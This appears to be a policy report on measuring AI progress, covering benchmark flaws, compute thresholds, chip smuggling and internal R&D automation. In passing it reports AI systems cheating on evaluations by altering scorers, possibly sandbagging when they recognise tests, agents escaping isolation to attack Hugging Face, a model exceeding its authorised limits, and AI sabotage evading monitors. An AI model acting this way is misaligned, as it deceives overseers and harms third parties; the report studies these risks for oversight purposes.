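Some tests stop being useful because models become too good at them. The best score on Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% fourteen months later. The test could hardly separate a weak model from a very weak one when scores were near 5%, and it can't show which of two strong models is better when both score near 98%. Epoch also corrected the problem set between the two results, so they don't cover exactly the same problems.

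Testers can continue a trend by introducing a harder test while the old one still works and running several models on both. METR did this with 14 models in January. Sarma and colleagues suggest benchmarks that get new questions every month, or programs that generate new ones during the test. Both make memorised answers less useful, but each new batch may be slightly easier or harder than the last, so testers would still have to run some models on consecutive batches.

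Other tests contain bad tasks. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, and found that some tasks were faulty and others had leaked into training data. Tasks that reject correct solutions lower every good model's score, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Leaked tasks raise scores, but they don't necessarily cancel out this effect, because different models saw different data.

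Careful testers also produce faulty tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53 of the original 170, or two in five. In most cases the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or a model could easily cheat. To find such faults, people have to read what the model did in failed runs and in suspiciously easy successes. Testers then have to rescore older models on the repaired test, or the change in scores will look like a jump in capability.

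METR also has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of these and estimated the times for the rest. When a new model solves nearly every task, the upper end of the curve depends on only a handful of tasks.

More long tasks would help, but people have to do them first. If three people each attempt 31 eight-hour tasks, METR needs 744 hours of skilled work. For month-long tasks of about 160 hours each, it would need nearly 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A government could afford this more easily than a non-profit, but it would still have to wait at least a month for the timings while models continued to improve.

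Cheating has become a serious problem as models get better at finding shortcuts. A model might, for example, look up the expected answer or alter the program that scores it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, leave it out, or accept it as a success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs. METR trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours, and the two higher values are far beyond that.

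There is no clearly right way to score a run in which a model cheats. The model may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. But models may cheat most on tasks they can't do, and leaving out those runs would then inflate the score. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. When there is no time for this, testers should publish the score under each method, because a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

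Weak elicitation causes the opposite error by producing a score below what the model can do. When METR moved its tests to different software in January, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 94 to 78 minutes, although the model and the tasks were the same. METR found that o3 really did score higher in the old software. Testers can reduce the problem by tuning their harness on separate practice tasks, trying more than one harness, and increasing the budget until scores stop rising.

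A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it normally would, or score below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This is a realistic concern because, in an AISI experiment, an AI agent confined to a test environment identified the institute and one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. It helps to make tests more realistic, read the model's actions closely and compare them with its behaviour in ordinary use, but a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence if the model may have known it was being tested.

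### From test scores to real work

Even a test with none of these faults measures only how well a model performs on that test. Governments mostly care about effects outside it, such as how much faster research gets done or whether more people can carry out an attack.

METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths varied greatly by field, and much of the data was less reliable than the software data.

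Better evidence comes from work that people wanted done. In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete real research tasks inside the company. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied a lot by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

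In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the real 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert the Epoch index into METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

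Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applies, a large gap of three to four times remains.

His argument about slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At that lower level of success, the length of real tasks that agents can handle more than doubled in seven months. So agents may be improving quickly on long tasks that they often fail, but slowly at doing shorter ones reliably. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, as they do on its own tasks. If real work doesn't follow this pattern, governments worried about job losses should track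 horizons at a different success rate from those worried about cyberattacks.

As in September, outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in OpenAI's figures.

To measure whether AI helps people make biological weapons, researchers have to run experiments because they cannot wait for real cases. In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks and let only one of two groups use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

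This result is only partly reassuring. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% range for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate. It makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using those models. The models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2026.

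The trial is still valuable because it measured what novices could do at a laboratory bench. A model can answer difficult biology questions correctly while its user ruins the experiment. A government that relied only on written tests could therefore overestimate the danger, but this trial alone might lead it to underestimate current models. Officials could reduce the delay by keeping a laboratory and a trial design ready, and repeating the trial whenever written scores rise substantially.

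### What a government test programme needs

A government that sets up its own tests should write tasks, keep them unpublished, and stop them leaking during the test. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside hosting company, for example, it looks for a company that stores none of the data. A government can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but for a closed model it needs the developer to promise not to store the data.

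Evaluators should time people on the tasks before testing models, and should include people whose abilities matter to the question. For a question about research automation, they should include both newcomers and experts who know the code. For a question about weapons, they should compare novices who have AI with a group that doesn't.

The programme should test every model with the same computing budget. Otherwise, a higher score might reflect more computing rather than a better model. Since a fixed budget may be too small for the newest models, the programme could also report scores at larger budgets.

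Tests need to repeat each task more times than most published ones do. In AISI's simulated attack, one version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for those success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so the difference could easily be chance. If a legal duty began at a 50% success rate, neither result would show whether the model had crossed that threshold.

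Officials should therefore decide in advance whether a duty applies when the best estimate reaches the threshold or when the upper end of the range does. Using the upper end is more cautious, and it gives developers a reason to allow more testing, since more runs usually narrow the range.

Evaluators' time with a model limits how many runs they can do. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release in September, and tested it on five tasks. AISI has published a tool that helps evaluators use limited runs by repeating each task only until its results settle. Long tasks are the hardest to repeat because each attempt takes more of the access period.

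## Compute, chips and spending as indirect signs of progress

Governments can test only finished models, so they also track the inputs to AI development, mainly computing power, chips, electricity and money. Because developers buy most of these from other companies before training begins, governments can measure them early and partly without the developers' help.

Training compute is by far the most common measure in existing AI rules, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The methods for calculating it are fairly settled, developers can estimate it in advance, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure.

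### How to estimate training compute

In a *dense* model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The standard estimate of its training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

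Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below California's threshold of 10^26.

Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, P should include only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. A model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens, regardless of its total parameter count. If that total were a trillion, using it as P would give 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about twenty times too high.

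The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate compute from the hardware they use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved. The guidelines' example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for 47 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 50,000 chips for the same time.

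Neither method is exact. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. The total also depends on what the developer includes. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100. It excludes compute for evaluations and failed experiments.

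### Compute thresholds since 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares this threshold with the EU's. No publicly known model had used that much compute, so the order was aimed at the next generation. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since these models may be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

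The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the EU's two thresholds for training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps identify general-purpose models of any kind. It corresponds roughly to a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

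California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that lawmakers wanted to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, while sparing smaller companies.

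| Threshold | Where it applies | Models it is aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US, 2023 executive order | The generation after GPT-4 | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | General-purpose models of any kind | In use since August 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Models as capable as the most advanced | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| 10^26 | California, SB 53 | Models that could cause a catastrophe | In force since January 2026 |

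Other rules use the same measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions US outbound investment rules, which restrict American funding of certain Chinese AI projects.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined compute with spending. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California Assembly analysis. By the H100 figures above, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, so a model at the compute threshold would have been exempt once chip time cost less than about $1.80 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost test exempts increasingly capable models.

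Thresholds also differ in how easily officials can change them. The European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). In California, an early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Lawmakers replaced this power with annual recommendations to the legislature, according to another California Assembly analysis.

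### Where compute and capability come apart

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed about every 6 months.

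These estimates have very different consequences for a fixed threshold. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in 2026 to match a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023.

| Compute needed halves every | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The new model would exceed the EU's threshold only at the slowest of the four rates. At the fastest, it would use less than a tenth of the threshold. The projection is rough, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using data up to 2023, and progress on useful tasks since then may have been faster or slower.

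Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still more capable, largely because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model.

Reinforcement learning also makes outside estimates harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that early rules focused on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but reinforcement learning has since become relatively more important. The EU and California now count reinforcement learning too. But outsiders who know a model's size and training data can apply the formula only to pre-training, because developers rarely publish how many practice attempts the model made afterwards.

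*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a bigger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A company could therefore train one model using 10^26 FLOP and distil much of its ability into another using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the first would be above the EU's threshold. If the company kept the first model internal, the only one on sale would be below the threshold.

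Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Repeated fine-tuning by different companies could therefore change what a model does while barely increasing its total training compute.

Training compute also leaves out the computation used when people run a model, and increasing that computation raised scores in the UK's tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that thresholds are useful for spotting potentially capable models during training, but cannot govern what happens afterwards. Adding expected use to the total wouldn't help much, because a developer can't know in advance how much computation its customers will use.

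Using compute to track progress requires knowing how much of it went into training each model. Governments with no right to demand that figure must rely on third-party estimates, and no public estimates appear to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, which matter most. Researchers need such estimates even for simple classifications. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used third-party figures and California's compute threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and placed France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below the threshold.

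A legal duty to report compute only partly solves the problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that companies do not always track exactly how much compute they use, and could claim that they spread it across several models or wasted much of it. Officials need evidence from outside the company to check such claims.

### Power, satellite images and customs records

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch estimates their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially informative, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can power about 70,000 of them. At half their peak speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 33 days.

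Data centres take many months to build, so satellite images can give a government early notice that a company will soon be able to train a much larger model. But the images don't show whether the company will use the site to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, because it would look much the same from above. Company spending figures have the same weakness, since an annual budget for data centres covers both uses, as well as land and buildings that will last through several generations of chips.

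A developer that wants to avoid attention could also split a training run across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Inspectors could then check the chips at each declared site and ask its operator how the chips' hours were used. If the unexplained hours are too few for a large training run, the operator probably didn't carry one out.

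The technology for basic tracking already exists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated both shipment tracking and periodic inspections as highly ready, meaning they face no technical obstacle. They gave their lowest rating to chips that securely report their own location. But governments today mostly have trade data collected for other purposes.

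Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The figure can't be converted into a number of chips because the customs category covers everything from laptops to AI servers. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) described similar figures as imports of graphics chips, which such data can't establish. The article also reported that Nvidia now records revenue by the customer's billing location, so its accounts do not show where the chips went either.

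Smugglers can also lie on customs forms. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with more than $12 million worth of advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026. The sender had declared them as ordinary electronic goods, so anyone relying on the declarations would have missed them.

### The Megaspeed hearings

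In December 2026, Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that large numbers of restricted chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials suspect its former managing director, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegations about her. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

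The most specific evidence is the serial numbers of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a single rack, which Bloomberg found in documents about a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, then traced it to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte would not say whether that customer was connected to Megaspeed. Reuters separately found Chinese financing records listing up to $270 million of AI computing equipment belonging to companies linked to Huang, much of it at the same site.

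South-East Asian officials have given conflicting accounts of where Megaspeed's hardware is. An anonymous Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police had found racks but no chips at Megaspeed's local subsidiary, and that investigators believed much of its hardware had gone to China (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, though Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Malaysian ministry was still investigating. Megaspeed has hired a law firm to count its chips but hasn't said how many it owns.

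Huang spoke to two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. He said in his opening statement that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

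Accounts of what Huang conceded that day differ slightly. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had acknowledged for the first time that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but had not specified that they were Nvidia's. Bloomberg reported that Huang did acknowledge the diversion of Nvidia chips. The committees have not yet released the transcript.

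Two days later, Huang was clearer at a public Senate hearing, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He did not concede that Megaspeed took part, but he now said that he had not believed it was diverting chips, that recent reports had raised further questions, and that he wanted to "get to the bottom of this" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026).

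Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's answer about sales to Megaspeed matters to anyone who counts chips. Eastland, Birnbaum and colleagues report in *US lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO Huang of 'willful blindness' on China risks* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang did not recall or know how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to the company. Nvidia presumably has the number in its records. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Huang had also previously said that Nvidia had sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion.

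Both claims could be true at the time of an inspection, and chips could still be smuggled. A count shows only where chips were on one day, and a sample misses the sites that nobody visits. In CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, said that a sufficiently sophisticated customer could have got around Nvidia's tracking.

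The allegations differ widely in scale. Even if each of its chips were three times as fast as an H100, the Shanghai rack would need about three years to reach the EU's threshold. If the $270 million of equipment consisted entirely of AI servers, at an assumed $50,000 per chip, it would include about 5,400 chips, which could reach the threshold in about six weeks at H100 speed. Officials have also alleged diversion worth billions of dollars. At the same price, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

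An estimate of China's computing power based on legal sales is therefore a minimum, and nobody can say publicly how much higher the true figure is. Estimates made the same way for Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia may be too high. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries remotely, so even a complete record of where chips are would not show who uses them.

Washington tightened its licensing rules for South-East Asia on 19 November. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The article reports that Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting chips, while Tom's Hardware says the country has required permits since July 2025. Either way, the request means that the Malaysian government did not know who had bought the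 chips. Sellers could routinely send such records to host governments, and inspectors could match serial numbers at each site several times a year.

### Compute as a first filter

Despite its flaws, compute has an advantage over tests because a large training run is a reason to look closely at a model even when evaluators don't yet know which dangers to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes this argument for using compute to trigger action, and proposes using capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

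The burden is also small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. A developer that exceeds the threshold with an unimpressive model loses little if it can ask for an exemption, as it can in the EU.

Critics think a fixed compute threshold will fail even at this modest task. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such thresholds are shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changeable. A fixed threshold can become too strict and too lenient at once, because it covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier as budgets grow, while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it. The California report adds that compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model, which also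 affects the risk.

The case for using compute as a first filter still seems stronger than the case against it, as long as officials don't treat a model below the threshold as safe. Compute is one of the few things a government can learn about a model before training ends, and notification takes little effort. The danger is that, without another source of information, nobody would examine the models the filter misses. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold is the right kind of remedy, but it works only if the Commission finds those models.

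Once a year, officials could take the models that score highest in their own tests and count how many were trained with less compute than the threshold. If several were, officials should lower the threshold or add a trigger based on test scores. For closed models, they would need the developer to report training compute truthfully.

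## Progress that stays inside the companies

If a developer truthfully reports its training compute, the government knows that a large model exists but not what the company does with it. The developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, and some models never reach customers.

Staff use each new model partly to build the next one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The research is mainly digital, success is often easy to measure, automating it would give a company an edge over its competitors, and companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. A company can also use a better model for further research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

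A company could therefore reach perhaps the most important milestone, greatly speeding up its own research, without releasing anything. If that research later leads to a better product, outsiders won't be able to tell from the product how the company made it.

Outsiders sometimes learn about internal use by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on cyber evaluations, thinking they were isolated. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and many of them helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard of it.

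### Three models that most people could not use

Anthropic has said that Claude Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). METR evaluated an early version in March 2026, and Anthropic gave a limited group of outside users access in April. A government that waited for the announcement probably learned of the model weeks after Anthropic's staff started using it.

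Even a few weeks can matter, because if task lengths doubled every four months, they would grow by about 30% in six weeks. This is also a favourable case, since Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview even though most people couldn't use it.

On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anyone who followed only product releases would have missed both a newer model and a warning about its behaviour. Outsiders also can't tell from a shelved release whether staff may still use the model, although OpenAI had said a few days earlier that it was pausing most work with its most capable models.

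OpenAI revealed more about another unreleased model on 6 October, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can verify these proofs without access to the model, so they are unusually good evidence of what it can do. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even a correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing it needed or how much people helped.

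### Why outsiders lack the figures

Outsiders may lack a figure for any of three reasons:

- **Nobody has measured it.** There is little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps other teams, or on how often mistakes made by AI get past human reviewers.
- **The company keeps it private.** Developers almost certainly know how they divide computing power between training, experiments and internal use, because they need this to control costs. Several leading companies have also stopped disclosing the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of some of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
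- **The company has published it, but outsiders can't check it.** Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is an example. Stanford HAI notes that even where independent tests are possible, they don't always confirm what developers report.

If nobody has measured something, requiring companies to report it will produce a hurried estimate at best, so somebody has to develop a method first. To get figures that companies keep private, a government can promise confidentiality or require companies to report them. To check published figures, it needs someone independent who can see the underlying records.

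### How to measure the automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some track how much of AI research is automated and how fast AI improves. Others track what the paper calls the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The table shows the main indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
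|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether a model could do research tasks, such as replicating a paper | The developer, and outside testers with access | Real research is messier, and test questions may be in the training data |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
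| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a fixed score requires each year | Mostly the developer | The cause may be larger training runs or better data rather than automation |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | The developer | People misjudge their own speed and stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
| Researchers' time | How much of the day goes to directing and checking AI | The developer, through tracking software | Time use also changes when the company changes priorities |
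| AI use in major decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as starting a training run | The managers who decide | Managers may understate AI's role to protect their reputation |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI sabotages research or hides misbehaviour | The developer's monitoring team | An AI that evades detection lowers the count |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | The developer, and partly public sites such as LinkedIn | Hiring also follows funding, and people may become more valuable until automation is complete |
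| Distribution of compute | How much computing goes to internal use of AI | The developer, with rough outside estimates | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change the shares |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | The developer's accountants | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |

Capital share is one of the easiest measures to calculate, but it can mislead when read alone because it also depends on the price of computing. A company that spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If computing becomes 20% more expensive, the share rises to 78%, even though AI does no more of the work than before.

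Reading several indicators together helps. For example, if AI takes part in more major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, there is good reason to worry regardless of the capital share. Another proposed indicator comes from an experiment in which testers tell an AI to sabotage research in a copy of the company's systems and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. This measures how good the safeguards are, but not whether an AI would attempt sabotage unprompted.

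Most of these indicators record automation that has already happened. Scores on research tests can rise earlier, but they are a poor guide to how much real research AI will do.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect confidential reports on AI use in major decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but less well when there are only a few frontier developers. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average can also hide a company that is far ahead, which is the one a government most needs to know about. Officials should see each company's figures, even if they publish only totals.

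### The figures from Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company used an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

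Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Claude rates its own work, so if it tends to overrate AI's contribution, adding more tasks won't correct the error. Independent reviewers could check this with fairly little effort. If they rated 400 tasks chosen at random, they could estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points.

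The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's role changed. The index counts tasks that reach level 4, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from just below that level to above it at once. The comparison could also be skewed if Anthropic used the July task list to produce the February figure, because that list would leave out work that staff had stopped doing by July and include work that hardly existed in February.

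Whether Anthropic has already reached the trigger that Sarma and colleagues proposed, the substantial automation of more than half of AI research, depends on these details. If level 4 counts as substantial, Anthropic was about halfway to the trigger in August and would reach about 50% after another six months if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month. If level 3 counts, it had passed the trigger long before August.

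Anthropic also published figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions in the month, that is over 21,000 blocked actions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people.

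A low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses misbehavior. Outside testing gives some reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index, with outsiders validating it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what employees have. With that access, the evaluators could check the ratings and the monitoring.

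### The figures from OpenAI

OpenAI found that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

Agents now account for about three-quarters of the hours worked. But an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, so this figure measures only how much staff use agents. The company's data on completed research tasks are more informative. From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, though people often still had to step in on the longer tasks. These data leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, this made the agents look better than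 they were.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown a lot over that period. Agents did more of almost every kind of research work, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what they produced. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

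Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks that AI leads, while OpenAI's three-quarters is a share of hours, so the two figures can't show which company is further ahead. To compare them, a government needs both companies to use the same definitions.

### How automation can grow faster than progress

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Outside evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted in August that the Mythos models were on a steeper trend in Anthropic's own tests, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

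These findings fit together with the rise to 26%, because speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

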